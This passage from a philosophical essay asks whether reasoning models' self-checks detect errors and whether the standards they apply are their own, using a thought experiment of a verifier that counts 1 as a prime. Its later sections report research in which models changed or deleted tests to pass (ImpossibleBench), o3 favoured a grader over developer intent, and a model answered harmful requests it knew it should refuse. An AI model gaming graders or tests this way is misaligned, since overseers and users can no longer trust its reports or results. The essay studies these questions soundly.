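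Bickhard doesn't think a trained neural network meets the criterion. He accepts that a network can sort inputs in ways that help a system form the right expectations, but denies that this amounts to representation. In *Interactivism* he describes its internal states as just a "trained transduction", meaning that the network has learned to convert one kind of signal into another.

This criticism fits a network that receives an image and returns a label. A reasoning model, however, runs again on text that includes its own earlier output. What it computes later can conflict with what it wrote earlier, and the conflict can change what it writes next. The trace therefore gives the model a chance to carry out steps 4 and 5, which a single classification does not, but whether it does so depends on the kind of check.

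### Four kinds of check

| Check | Is there an expected outcome? (steps 1–3) | Can it fail to arrive? (step 4) | Does failure affect what follows? (step 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program | Yes, such as a passed test | Yes, because the computer produces the output | Yes, though the agent may not find the right repair |
| Comparing a result with a target in the prompt | Yes, a match with the target | Yes | Yes, according to intervention experiments |
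| Recomputing 17 × 24 | Unclear | Yes, if the second calculation doesn't just copy the first | Only if the conflict causes the change |
| Repeating the answer | In words only | No | There is no failure to respond to |

Running a program fits the account best. An agent runs a test expecting it to pass, but the computer determines the result. The output enters the model's context and changes its activations, so the outcome is also internal to the model, as the account requires. If the program crashes because a library is missing, the agent has found a false assumption it may never have stated. The crash doesn't always reveal the cause, which may be one reason why Luo and colleagues' terminal agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

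Bickhard says only an embodied agent can interact with its environment, which could exclude a terminal agent, since it has no body in the usual sense. But its commands change something outside the model, and what it reads next depends on those changes. Bickhard also expects representation to develop in artificial agents and gives robots as his example, so requiring a body doesn't limit representation to animals.

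The second case is the comparison circuit in Lee, Sun and colleagues' Countdown model. If the internal state that promotes "this works" doesn't arise, the model writes "not" and tries another combination. This is close to a literal example of step 4, where the error is the system's failure to enter the expected state. The experiments that disabled attention heads give causal evidence for step 5. However, the circuit can detect only that a result misses the target, so a miscalculation that happens to produce the target number passes the check.

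Bickhard raises an objection that might apply here, using the philosopher Robert Cummins's example of a toy car. A peg follows a slot in a card and turns the car's front wheels, so a card with the right slot steers the car through a maze. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard points out that getting through the maze is the observer's goal. If the observer wanted the car to hit a certain wall instead, the same card would be wrong, but nothing in the car would have changed.

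Unlike the car, which doesn't respond to hitting a wall, the Countdown model accepts different results if someone changes the target number in the prompt. But the user chose the target and training made the model pursue it, so it remains an open question whose standard it is.

Recomputation is harder to classify because different processes can produce the same text. After writing 398, the model may predict that it will get 398 again, get 408 instead, and change its answer because the two conflict. Or it may multiply more accurately the second time and continue with the latest number without registering a conflict. It would then have corrected its answer without detecting an error, because no prediction failed.

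The injected-error test somewhat supports the first possibility, since planted mistakes influenced when OLMo-3 wrote "wait". But the word could appear before the model had recomputed anything, so the test doesn't show that it was a response to a mismatch between expected and actual results. A better test would change the first result, hold the recomputation fixed, and measure whether the model responds to the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues found at least one case where a model kept its wrong answer despite a correct self-check in the trace, so that check fails step 5.

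It is also unclear what a model interacts with when it does arithmetic. Bickhard faces the same question about numbers, since nobody can physically interact with the number three. He imagines a routine that tries an action three times before giving up. The number three is then a property of the routine, and a second-level system that interacts with the routine could represent it. A model that rechecks its multiplication is similar in some ways, because its later computation works on the results of its earlier computation. However, the same network does both, and it mainly rechecks the number it wrote, whereas Bickhard's second-level system interacts with the routine's organisation.

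The last row of the table is the trace that reads "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 398." It is worded as a check, but the model can write "yes" just by copying its earlier answer, so the check can't fail. On Bickhard's account, a check must be able to fail. Other confirmatory reflections may meet this criterion if they are full recalculations that could have given a different result.

### Checking the trace against itself

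Philosophical sceptics have long argued that nobody can detect errors in their own representations. To do so, a person would have to step outside their own mind and compare their representations with the world. Any check they can perform uses more of their own representations, so it is circular. Bickhard believes his account escapes this problem because the expected and actual outcomes are both internal, so the system can compare them, while the environment affects which outcome occurs.

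A terminal agent can find its own errors this way, but it's not obvious that a model can when it checks its reasoning by writing more, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the check. If the model misreads 17 × 24 as 17 × 26, it can recompute the product repeatedly and get 442 every time. The check tests whether the parts of the trace are consistent with each other, which they can be even when the trace is wrong.

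The Polish philosopher Krystyna Bielecka offers a possible reply. Her doctoral thesis, *Znaczenie pojęcia błędnych reprezentacji w teoriach reprezentacji umysłowych*, argues that a system can represent only if it can detect errors in its own representations. An English summary of her book, *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019), presents coherence as the means of doing this. When two of its representations conflict, the system can tell that something is wrong without an external check.

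Checking a trace for coherence works because a conflict gives more information than agreement. The product of 17 and 24 can't be both 398 and 408, so a trace that gives both results must contain an error. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, since a trace could give 398 twice, but Bickhard's criterion requires only fallible error detection. The check doesn't show which of the conflicting results to reject, so correcting the error requires something more, such as another method of calculation. It also misses any mistake that the model repeats consistently, such as a misread question.

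*Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Coherence as a guide to truth?", 2020), a commentary on the book, gives coherence a larger role, suggesting that the drive for coherence also shapes how a system acquires and revises its representations. It considers counterexamples in which this drive seems to produce false representations, but argues that they are only apparent and that coherence remains the basis of the system's "epistemic hygiene".

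The models that collapsed when trained on majority votes gave answers that agreed almost perfectly and were mostly wrong. Their collapse is evidence against rewarding agreement between final answers, but it doesn't refute Bielecka's proposal, which concerns coherence within a single output. The vote missed contradictions such as a correct calculation of the sugar in a solution followed by a final answer of 0, which a check of the whole trace could have caught. Rewarding coherence within the trace could have its own problems, since a model could avoid contradictions by writing less.

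Bielecka also disagrees with Bickhard about the role of history. She works within teleosemantics, the family of theories that includes Millikan's, in which a mechanism's history determines what it is for. Her coherence check offers a way around the frog problem, because the frog doesn't need to know its history if it has a mechanism that registers conflicts between its states. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, a 2020 chapter by Bielecka and Miłkowski, argues that a representation's truth or falsity makes a causal difference if the representing mechanism contains an error detector or interacts with one.

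Piekarski (2020) doubts that this settles where the norm comes from. In *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego*, he argues that teleosemantic accounts have difficulty with two problems, which he calls attribution and the observer. He still defends Bielecka's approach, but proposes adding an account in which norms are real features of mechanisms and the environment constrains them.

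### Where the learning signal comes from

A different objection concerns how the model learned to check. Bickhard holds that a system can learn to represent only if it can detect its own errors. Without that ability, what looks like learning is "pre-designed", because something else has already fixed the result. RLVR seems to fit this description, because the model's own checks affect training only through the answer the verifier grades.

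If the reference answer for 17 × 24 were mistakenly 398, training would discourage a correction to 408, as a wrong majority vote does. Training therefore reinforces checks that lead to answers the verifier accepts, even when the verifier is wrong. After training, a check can guide the rest of the trace, but it doesn't change the parameters.

One reply is to treat the model, the verifier and the training algorithm as a single system. That system detects errors and learns from them by trying variations and eliminating those that fail, which is how Bickhard thinks all learning must work. But the verifier is gone when people use the model, so that system no longer exists. The reply shows that error-guided learning took place, but not that the finished model can do it.

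Another reply is that Bickhard wants error detection to explain behaviour that responds to error, as well as learning. A model that writes "(not 28)" and tries a different combination behaves this way. Bickhard also suggests that thought may work by producing many candidate representations, most of which fade while those that meet certain constraints survive. A trace full of rejected attempts is somewhat similar, but the effects of rejecting an attempt last only as long as the trace, so a model that catches a slip in one conversation is just as likely to make it in the next.

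Bickhard's own argument against basing function on history also limits the objection. In a thought experiment of Millikan's, a lion pops into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. On Millikan's theory, the new lion's heart has no function because it has no evolutionary past. Bickhard objects that the two animals work exactly the same way, so a function that only one of them has makes no difference to anything.

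Two models with identical parameters will detect the same errors in the same circumstances, whether the parameters came from a verifier's rewards, from imitating R1's text or from chance. We therefore can't determine from the source of the training signal whether the finished model detects its errors. The source can only show that the model didn't acquire this ability through its own error detection.

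Having the model supply the signal doesn't solve the problem either. A majority vote can mark a single output wrong for differing from the majority answer, but it has no outside standard for checking that answer. In terms of Bickhard's steps, the majority answer always reaches the expected outcome because it defines that outcome.

### Self-maintenance

Language models have more trouble meeting a further condition. Any machine could enter countless states that it doesn't, and this is usually not an error. For it to be an error, something has to make the expected state the one the machine should have entered. Bickhard derives this "should" from what keeps the system in existence.

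He starts with two kinds of stability. An atom stays as it is unless enough energy hits it, and it needs nothing from its surroundings. A candle flame exists only while it is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the unchanging state that an isolated system settles into. The flame helps keep itself out of that state. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax and keeps the gas hot enough to burn, and the rising warm air draws in fresh oxygen.

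Unlike a flame, which can only burn, a bacterium can change what it does. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it becomes more concentrated, and tumbles in place when the concentration falls. Bickhard calls a process functional for such a system if it helps the system continue to exist. Swimming towards less sugar is then a mistake by a norm that doesn't depend on any observer. The norm for expected outcomes has the same source, because choosing the right interaction helps the organism survive.

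Language models don't seem to meet this condition. Their parameters can sit unchanged on a disk with the power off, more like an atom than a flame. The chips that run a model need a constant supply of energy, but people provide it, and the model doesn't help maintain that supply by changing 398 to 408. Bickhard gives a similar example of a vat of chemicals whose reactions continue only because pumps keep refilling it.

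Bickhard describes his five steps as purely functional relations, so a machine can carry them out without having a stake in the result. On his view, a machine that detects mismatches but doesn't maintain itself has the right organisation but lacks the norm that would make a mismatch an error for the machine.

A wrong answer that is not an error for the model could still be an error for someone else. Bickhard treats functions as relative to the system they help to maintain, so a parasite's heart may serve a function for the parasite while harming the host. Similarly, a model's self-check may serve a function for the user who relies on the answer. The check would then detect an error for the user.

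One might reply that correct answers help keep the model running, because customers pay for them and the money buys electricity. Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions to stability are a challenge for his account. If the payments count as self-maintenance, a business arrangement gives the model's checks their function. If they don't, he needs a reason to exclude them but include the flame's air currents, which also depend on outside conditions such as gravity. One possible reason is that the flame produces its air currents directly, while people decide whether to keep a model running and may well keep an inaccurate one.

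Even those who accept the self-maintenance condition disagree about how it relates to error. Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, accepts it and attributes a minimal "natural self-interest" to every self-maintaining system far from equilibrium. In his account, representation begins when such a system can switch appropriately between different ways of maintaining itself, and the ability to detect errors may develop at that level. Self-maintenance therefore doesn't guarantee error detection, but this leaves open whether a system could detect errors without maintaining itself.

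The most direct recent dispute over the condition is about consciousness. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) draw on Bickhard to argue that a system with a metabolism has a real stake in its own future, which a computer lacks. Kanai objects that a machine's causal organisation exists whether or not anyone interprets it, since one voltage constrains another without an observer. Bishop and Nasuto reply that two systems can have the same causal organisation when only one has anything at stake. Chrisley objects that even if computation isn't enough for consciousness, it could be an essential part of a larger set of conditions that is. They reply that the physical processes alone account for what Chrisley credits to computation, and that calling them computation adds nothing.

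Kanai's point is more useful for error detection than for consciousness. In the Countdown model, whether the state that promotes "this works" arises, and how the model then acts, does not depend on an observer. This supports steps 4 and 5, but not the claim that the model should have reached that state. Bishop and Nasuto's position is compatible with this. They accept mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie's distinction, under which a system can anticipate the future without being alive, and they mention AI networks whose predictive models depend on outside agents to build and maintain them.

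Bickhard's comparison of the two lions can also be used against his own condition. Suppose the same model runs in a data centre and in a robot that must solve sums to recharge its battery. Both copies write 398, recompute the product, register the conflict and change the answer to 408. Under Bickhard's condition, only the robot's 398 could be an error for the system that wrote it, although the two checks are identical. He could reply that the cases differ causally, because a robot that keeps making mistakes will run out of power, whereas the two lions behave identically whatever their ancestry. That difference is real, but it concerns what happens after an error. It explains why mistakes matter to the robot's survival, but gives no reason to deny that the model in the data centre detected the same conflict.

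## Ownership of the standard: the model's own norm or an imitation of the verifier's

A model that detects a conflict between 398 and 408 and settles on 408 has applied some standard to its work, but that standard could be its own or an imitation of the verifier's. Whoever set the Countdown puzzles chose the targets, and DeepSeek chose the reference answers for R1-Zero. This suggests that such models check their work against a borrowed standard, but it doesn't settle the question, because people also learn arithmetic from teachers who mark their answers, and an adult who adds up a restaurant bill twice isn't imitating a teacher.

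### Three readings of a self-check

On the *copy* reading, the model has learned which answers the verifier accepts. When it writes in a self-check that a result is wrong, it is in effect predicting that the verifier would reject that result.

On the *tracking* reading, the self-check and the verifier respond to the same fact, such as the product of 17 and 24, by different means. They agree because each is usually right.

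On the *ownership* reading, the model tracks whether its answer meets the standard and also holds that standard as its own. It applies the standard even when it isn't rewarded for doing so, treats a violation as a reason to change its answer, and can defend, question or revise the standard.

When the verifier is right, a model's verdicts alone can't show whether it applies its own norm or imitates the verifier's, so we need cases where the verifier is wrong. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) credits Højmark and colleagues with a similar point about graders in general: a model that pursues the grader's judgement and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

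### A verifier that counts 1 as a prime

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. The primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the person who wrote the answer key also counted 1, so the verifier accepts only 5, instead of 4, as the number of primes up to 10. For the same reason, the key gives 9 primes up to 20 instead of 8, and 18 instead of 17 as the sum of the primes up to 10. Some answers are unaffected, since the product of the primes up to 10 is 210 with or without the 1. Counting 1 as a prime isn't absurd, because some mathematicians still did so in the early twentieth century.

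Suppose a model answers the first question 16 times, giving 4 as the answer in 14 outputs and 5 in the other two. GRPO gives each 5 an advantage of +2.65 and each 4 an advantage of −0.38. One of the 14 outputs might list 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, then continue "wait, 1 is not a prime" and cross it off. Training makes that correction less likely. If the answer had been 4 in all 16 outputs, every advantage would have been zero and the faulty key would have had no effect.

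The three readings lead to different expectations.

| | Copy | Tracking | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Answers and checks both move to 5 | Answers move to 5, but checks may go on excluding 1 for a while | The same as tracking, because the model never sees the key |
| On unrewarded tasks, such as factorising 12 | The 1 appears wherever the task resembles the marked questions | The model leaves 1 out | The model leaves 1 out and objects when someone else includes it |
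| When someone shows the model the definition | It still approves 5 if it expects the same verifier | It recounts and gets 4 | It recounts, gets 4 and corrects earlier answers that relied on the other count |

The first row is the least informative because each update changes the parameters whatever standard the model holds, so with enough training any model might end up answering 5. Other changes are more useful to look at. For example, a trace that lists 2, 3, 5 and 7 and then gives the answer 5 would suggest that the check is still intact and the model has learned to ignore it.

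Training could also change what the model counts as a prime. If the model came to count 1 as prime, it would check each number up to 20 and find 9 primes instead of 8, and it would list 1 among the prime factors of 12. It would be computing its answers rather than recalling them, but using a different definition of "prime" from the question's.

In the test with the definition, a switch to 4 might show only that the model accepts any definition it is given, since language models tend to follow whatever is in the prompt. Giving the model a false definition would control for this. If the prompt defines a prime as a number with at most three divisors, a model that simply complies will count 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 and answer 7. A model that holds the usual standard as its own should object that 4 and 9 aren't primes.

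Baum and colleagues discuss a real counterpart to this thought experiment in programming, ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by violating the specification. The specification corresponds to the definition of a prime and the tests to the faulty key. Frontier models frequently violated the specification to pass, for example by changing or deleting tests, and stronger models generally did so more. Baum and colleagues also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3, over a reinforcement learning run without safety training, increasingly prioritized the grader's judgement over what developers or users intended.

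These results fit the copy reading of what models do, but they are weaker evidence about how models check. A model that deletes a test may well have detected that its program doesn't meet the specification. In another experiment described by Baum and colleagues, a model trained in environments with exploitable rewards answered 29% of harmful requests when a visible grader rewarded answering, compared with 0.7% before the training. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that it should refuse. A model can therefore recognize one standard and act on another, so an answer of 5 doesn't by itself show that 5 passes the model's check.

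### The argument from origin

One argument against ownership starts from where the standard came from:

1. Training shaped the model's checks only through the reward.
2. Other people decided what earns the reward.
3. A standard that others impose on a system through reward is not the system's own.
4. Therefore the standard in the model's checks is not its own.

The first premise is too strong, because base models already show some sensitivity to errors before any training on rewards. But this does little to show that the standard is the model's own, since the sensitivity came from text that people wrote, and a defender of the argument can widen the premise to cover all training.

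The reward also doesn't fully determine the standard a model learns. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, point out that if two models behave identically wherever training scores them, training can't favour one over the other. What they do elsewhere depends on inductive bias, the tendencies that come from the architecture, the learning algorithm and earlier training. When the answer key is correct, counting primes and predicting the verifier give the same answers, so the reward doesn't settle which one a model learns to do. This weakens the claim that the developers imposed one particular standard, but a standard doesn't become the model's own just because nobody chose it.

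The dispute turns mainly on the third premise. The philosopher Fred Dretske's account of learning implies nearly the opposite, that a history of reward can give an internal state a job to do for the individual that learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an output to count as an action:

- A type of internal state correlates with some feature of the environment.
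- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and a connection forms between the state and pecking. Before, the state only carried information about pellets. Now the bird uses it as an indicator of them, and in Dretske's view it represents them. The bird acquired this connection through its own history, whereas a thermostat has a state that correlates with temperature and switches on the heating because its manufacturer arranged it that way.

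A self-check can fit the same pattern. Suppose some internal state tends to occur after a faulty step, and the model recomputes more often in that state. If recomputing there leads to more correct answers, RLVR will tend to strengthen the link between the state and recomputing because the state correlates with errors. OLMo-3's markers became more sensitive to planted errors during zero-RL, which is at least consistent with this. On Dretske's account, the reward would then be the reason the state works as an error signal for the model, and premise 3 would be false.

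Dretske's account can explain how a standard becomes the model's own without making it a standard of correctness, as the case of the faulty verifier shows. When the answer key is correct, the internal state correlates both with wrong answers and with answers the verifier rejects, and either correlation could explain the learning. When the key is faulty, only the correlation with the verifier's rejections explains it. After enough training, the model could have a state whose learned function is to flag 4. That function would belong to the model as much as the bird's belongs to the bird, but it would come from a mistake in the key.

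Dretske would not have applied the account to language models. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible because an artificial thing can't be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had earlier discussed learning in neural networks. R1-Zero seems to be both artificial and a product of learning. DeepSeek built the model and chose the algorithm, but nobody wrote the connections that lead it to recheck a step.

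Daniel Dennett objected to the learning requirement by asking why evolution or design couldn't establish the connection just as well. Butlin replies that thermostats would then count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He adds that an agent arguably needs some independence from what its designers knew, but grants that the requirement needs a fuller defence.

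A theory of desire also counts against premise 3. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* describes the reward theory of Arpaly and Schroeder, in which intrinsic desires are states of a reward-based learning system. In an example, Louis dances with Ella, who smiles when he steps correctly. His representation of her smile makes a learning signal in his brain more likely, and the signal strengthens the connection between what he saw and how he moved. If human desires work like this, a link to reward doesn't make a standard foreign.

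The comparison with Louis is imperfect. He perceives the smile, and the system that releases the signal is part of him. In RLVR, the verifier's score goes to the training program, and the model doesn't receive it as input. The signal also stops when training ends, while Louis can go on learning from smiles.

Even if a model's standards derive from human ones, they can still be the standards the model applies when it checks its work. *Interrogating artificial agency* makes a similar point about agency, arguing that an artificial agent could still act even if its agency were in some sense parasitic on human agency.

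### Butlin on learning, goals and agency

Butlin thinks Dretske's three conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them all but doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It learned to label pictures through training that compared its output with the correct label. It has internal patterns that correlate with pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of them.

For Butlin, an agent must also learn from the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning provides this because an output affects the next input and a reward measures success over a whole episode. Butlin illustrates it with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q of the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

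R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, a′ the best action there, and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose an action earns nothing at once, so R is 0, but leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 0.5. If γ is 1 and the action's own estimate is 0, the difference is +0.5, and the algorithm raises its estimate of the action. Credit for a reward passes back in this way to the actions that made it possible.

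A "wait" in a reasoning trace plausibly has instrumental value, since it earns no reward by itself but can put the model in a better position to reach the right answer. GRPO doesn't pass credit back step by step as Q-learning does, but Butlin also counts Monte Carlo control, a simpler method that only records the total reward following each action. GRPO is similar in that it uses the reward of the completed output.

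Whether this makes R1-Zero an agent depends on what counts as one output. If each token is an output, the model's outputs become its later inputs, and training rewards tokens for what follows them. If the whole trace is one output, the model receives a question, acts once and gets a score. That looks like a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and its choices don't affect the situations it faces next. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. The token-by-token description seems better, because each update changes the probability of a token given the tokens before it. The question hardly arises for an agent that runs commands in a terminal, because the results of its commands become its later inputs.

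On Butlin's account, base models aren't agents, because nothing they predict in training affects their later inputs. Butlin also denies agency to a system that learns to mimic a reinforcement learner perfectly through supervised learning, because its own learning was not sensitive to instrumental value. R1's distilled copies learned in this way. Oddly, the same "wait", in the same place and with the same effect, could then be part of an action in R1 but not in a copy. R1 would remain an agent after training stopped, because its outputs would still result from the right kind of learning history.

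Butlin thinks such histories give rise to norms, in the broad sense of non-arbitrary standards of success, such as the function of a part or the goal of a whole system. But reinforcement learning produces the goal of getting more reward. In the prime example, 5 serves that goal and 4 doesn't. If Butlin is right, R1-Zero's checks are subject to a norm that applies to the model itself, but that norm is closer to "give an answer the verifier accepts" than to "give the right answer".

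### The argument from procedure

The next argument defends the model against the charge of copying:

1. The verifier compares the final answer with an answer key.
2. The model has no answer key and has to work the answer out.
3. A check that reaches its verdict by a different procedure, without access to the other's verdict, is not a copy of it.
4. Therefore the model's self-check is not a copy of the verifier's check.

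In the prime example, the verifier contains the number 5 but nothing about divisors. A model that lists the numbers up to 10 and tests each one does something the verifier can't, and it can use the same method for limits that never appeared in training.

However, the second premise isn't always true. A model may have memorised an answer, or learned what answers of a certain kind tend to look like. Many final checks mostly repeat the earlier reasoning without working the answer out again. The argument therefore covers only checks that involve a real computation.

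A model can also copy the verifier without remembering answers. RISE rewards the model for predicting the score that the verifier gave its solution. The model has no answer key and may reason at length, but if the verifier used the faulty key, RISE would reward the model for giving full marks to the answer 5. A model that uses a different procedure from the verifier's could therefore still be copying it, if that procedure serves to predict the verifier's score.

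A model can do its own counting and still take its target from elsewhere. The model that learned to treat 1 as a prime computes each answer itself, but the answer key determined which numbers it counts as prime. In Countdown, even the procedures are nearly the same, since the model and the verifier both compare a result with a target in the question. This similarity does not make the model's comparison less accurate, and a more unusual method would not make the target its own.

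The argument does support the narrower claim that a check that computes an answer can disagree with the verifier, and that when it does, the model has evidence the verifier didn't supply. How often training preserves this independence depends on the errors in the verifier's answer key. Suppose that 2% of the reference answers are wrong. A model that always gives the true answer is then rewarded on 98% of questions, while one that perfectly predicts the key is rewarded on all of them. If the errors are random, a model can gain the last 2% only by memorising individual questions, but if they follow a rule, such as counting 1 as a prime, it can learn the rule and apply it to new questions. Systematic errors are therefore more likely to change the standard a model uses to check its answers.

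### The argument from authority

The third argument requires more of an owner than a history or a method:

1. To hold a norm as one's own, one must be able to endorse it, question it or revise it.
2. A model can't do this with the standard that its checks apply.
3. Therefore the standard is not the model's own.

The first premise has a long history in philosophy. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and that a norm has authority over them if they can endorse it on reflection. John Haugeland, who had earlier written that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn, makes a related demand in his essay *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998). Chess players must be able to recognise an illegal move and must also refuse to let it stand. When something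 happens that their standards rule out, they have to find the fault, which may lie in what they saw, how they applied the standards, or the standards themselves.

Haugeland's demand can be applied to the faulty verifier. Someone who counts four primes and then learns that the answer key gives five could recount, suspect the key, or reconsider the definition of a prime by asking why mathematicians exclude 1. One reason is that excluding 1 gives every whole number above 1 exactly one prime factorisation, apart from the order of the factors. If 1 were prime, 6 could be factorised as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and so on.

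In ordinary RLVR the model can't do any of this because the key never appears in its context. The conflict between 4 and 5 shows up only in the advantages, and the update takes effect without the model reasoning about which answer is right. This supports the second premise better than any claim about what models are like inside, but it applies only to training. In use, someone can tell the model that the key gives 5, and the model can answer that the key's answer seems to include 1 as a prime.

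Such an answer may not show that the model questions the standard. Baum and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which developers give a model written rules to reason about. They argue that a model can have a rule in view without being governed by it, because training also scores the model's reasoning about the rule. A fluent defence of excluding 1 might then be one more learned output. But this suspicion applies to any trained speaker, including a mathematics student. A better test would be whether the defence affects the model's later checks.

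There are also objections to the first premise. Small children can get a sum wrong by a standard they have never reflected on, and *Interrogating artificial agency* points out that primitive actions may not require reasons. Korsgaard's defenders can accept this, because an agent can be subject to a norm without owning it. Some machines may also fall between being subject to a norm and owning it. According to *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. A reasoning model that tries several approaches before choosing one is somewhat similar, although it does so by writing text rather than running a separate search.

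"Authority" can also mean permission. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum and colleagues say that human moral competence comes with a standing to weigh reasons, make exceptions and have the final say over one's own conduct. They argue that deployed AI systems have no claim to this standing by default. That may be right, but ownership of an arithmetical standard doesn't depend on it. A pupil who is sure that 1 isn't a prime still owns that standard, even if they have no say over the marking and count 1 as a prime to get the mark.

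### Can a system trained by optimisation respond to norms?

Sarma's preprint *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) gives a more sweeping reason to deny ownership. According to Sarma, a system responds to norms only if it treats some boundaries as absolute, instead of weighing them against benefits, and has a mechanism that stops its processing when it is about to cross such a boundary. Sarma argues that optimisation rules out both because it puts every value on a single scale and always continues towards the highest score.

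R1-Zero's reward puts accuracy and format on a single scale by adding their scores with equal weight. If each score is 0 or 1, a wrong answer inside the proper tags gets the same reward as a right answer outside them.

Sarma argues for the alarm with a regress about self-monitoring. Every physical system's processing sometimes fails, so a system that respects norms needs a monitor. If the monitor works by inference, it relies on the same capacity that may have failed. Checking the monitor would take another monitor, and so on without end. Sarma concludes that the alarm must interrupt the reasoning directly and not be a product of it. It is comparable to the pain that makes a person pull a hand away from a hot stove, or to a watchdog timer, a piece of hardware that resets a computer when its main program hangs.

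Self-checks do have a real weakness here, since a model that misreads a question can confirm the same wrong answer every time. But the regress implies only that no self-monitor can guarantee its own reliability. Even an unreliable check can raise accuracy, as Yu and colleagues proved for a simplified setting. A direct alarm doesn't avoid the reliability problem either. A watchdog timer can detect that a program has hung, but not that it has counted 1 as a prime. To detect that error, an alarm must tell primes from other numbers, which takes the kind of computation that can go wrong.

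The larger difficulty is inferring how a system works from how it was trained. Sarma's argument applies to systems in which maximising an objective determines every internal change. Optimisation selected R1-Zero's parameters during training, but the finished network neither computes a reward nor optimises one when it runs.

Sarma relies on a similar distinction to exempt people. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, but the resulting mechanisms follow their own logic and don't calculate fitness from moment to moment, so they could include a genuine alarm. If that reply works for evolution, it should probably work for gradient descent too. It shows only that training by optimisation doesn't exclude such an alarm, not that a trained network contains one.

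Baum and colleagues defend a more careful version of the claim. They argue that a reward can teach a norm only as a price, meaning a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. Their example is an email agent that must keep messages confidential. An agent that holds confidentiality as a norm would not treat the chance to close a deal as a reason to disclose a message, whereas one that has learned only a price would disclose it for a sufficiently valuable deal. They restrict the claim to what training encodes and selects for, and allow that something like a real constraint might emerge inside a network.

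This matters less for ordinary mathematics problems than for confidentiality, because a right answer earns the reward and the model has little to gain by giving it up. With the faulty key, the model loses its reward when it answers correctly. If it treats correctness only as something to weigh against reward, training will teach it to give correctness up. This analysis doesn't apply in the same way to the distilled models because, as Baum and colleagues note, fine-tuning on examples attaches no penalty to violations.

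### Would a self-set standard be a standard?

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to doubt that setting its own standard would be enough for a model to own it, which the arguments from origin and authority can seem to imply. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes a sign in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns, with only their own impression to settle whether it is the same sensation. Whatever seems right to the diarist will be right, so he concludes that in this case there is no such thing as being right.

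A model whose own verdict settled what counts as a prime would be in the position of Wittgenstein's diarist. It could answer that there are four primes up to 10, or five, and no check could show that it was wrong. Training a model on the majority vote of its own answers comes close to this and can end in collapse. A model that repeats its answer to confirm it is much like the man in Wittgenstein who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

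If a model were completely independent, so that its say-so alone decided whether an answer was right, it would have no standard to own. A plausible account of ownership therefore has to allow that something else decides. Once "prime" is defined, the number of primes up to 10 doesn't depend on the model, the verifier or the person who wrote the answer key. So an outside verifier doesn't in itself threaten ownership. It can give the model's checks something to be wrong about, provided that the verifier can be wrong too.

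Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success are its own. Their approach is enactive, meaning that they understand perception and thought as active engagement with the world. They accept that reinforcement learning meets part of what normativity requires, because a reinforcement learner can judge behaviour by its consequences over time. However, the criteria still come from outside, through the reward function.

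Rafiee and Sutton deny that language models have either. In their view, these models imitate patterns in human text and can't evaluate their outputs without an external signal. They don't discuss RLVR, but it applies reinforcement learning to a language model, so their judgments of both would cover it. Their denial is also hard to reconcile with the Countdown experiments, where a model compared its result with the target and acted on the difference while no reward was present. This behavior is closer to their description of control systems, which continually measure their distance from a target that someone else has set.

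Rafiee and Sutton, like Bickhard, look to self-maintenance for criteria that come from the system itself. Such criteria would pass Wittgenstein's test, because an organism can't decide what keeps it alive. But self-maintenance seems the wrong source for the standards of arithmetic, since there are four primes up to 10 whether or not believing so helps anyone survive. If people can hold those standards as their own, a standard can belong to a system without coming from its needs.

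### Observations that would separate the readings

The most direct experiment would train a model on prime-counting questions with the faulty key, which counts 1 as a prime, and then test it on unrewarded questions. Suppose the model has learned to answer that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4. Up to 30, there are 10 primes, or 11 if 1 is included.

| Count up to 30 | Prime factors of 12 | What the pattern suggests |
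|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 2, 3 | The model memorised the key's answer to one question |
| 11 | 2, 2, 3 | It learned what the verifier accepts on counting questions |
| 11 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | It learned a different definition and computes from it |
| Lists the 10 primes, then answers 11 | 2, 2, 3 | Its check still tracks primes, but the learned answer overrides it |

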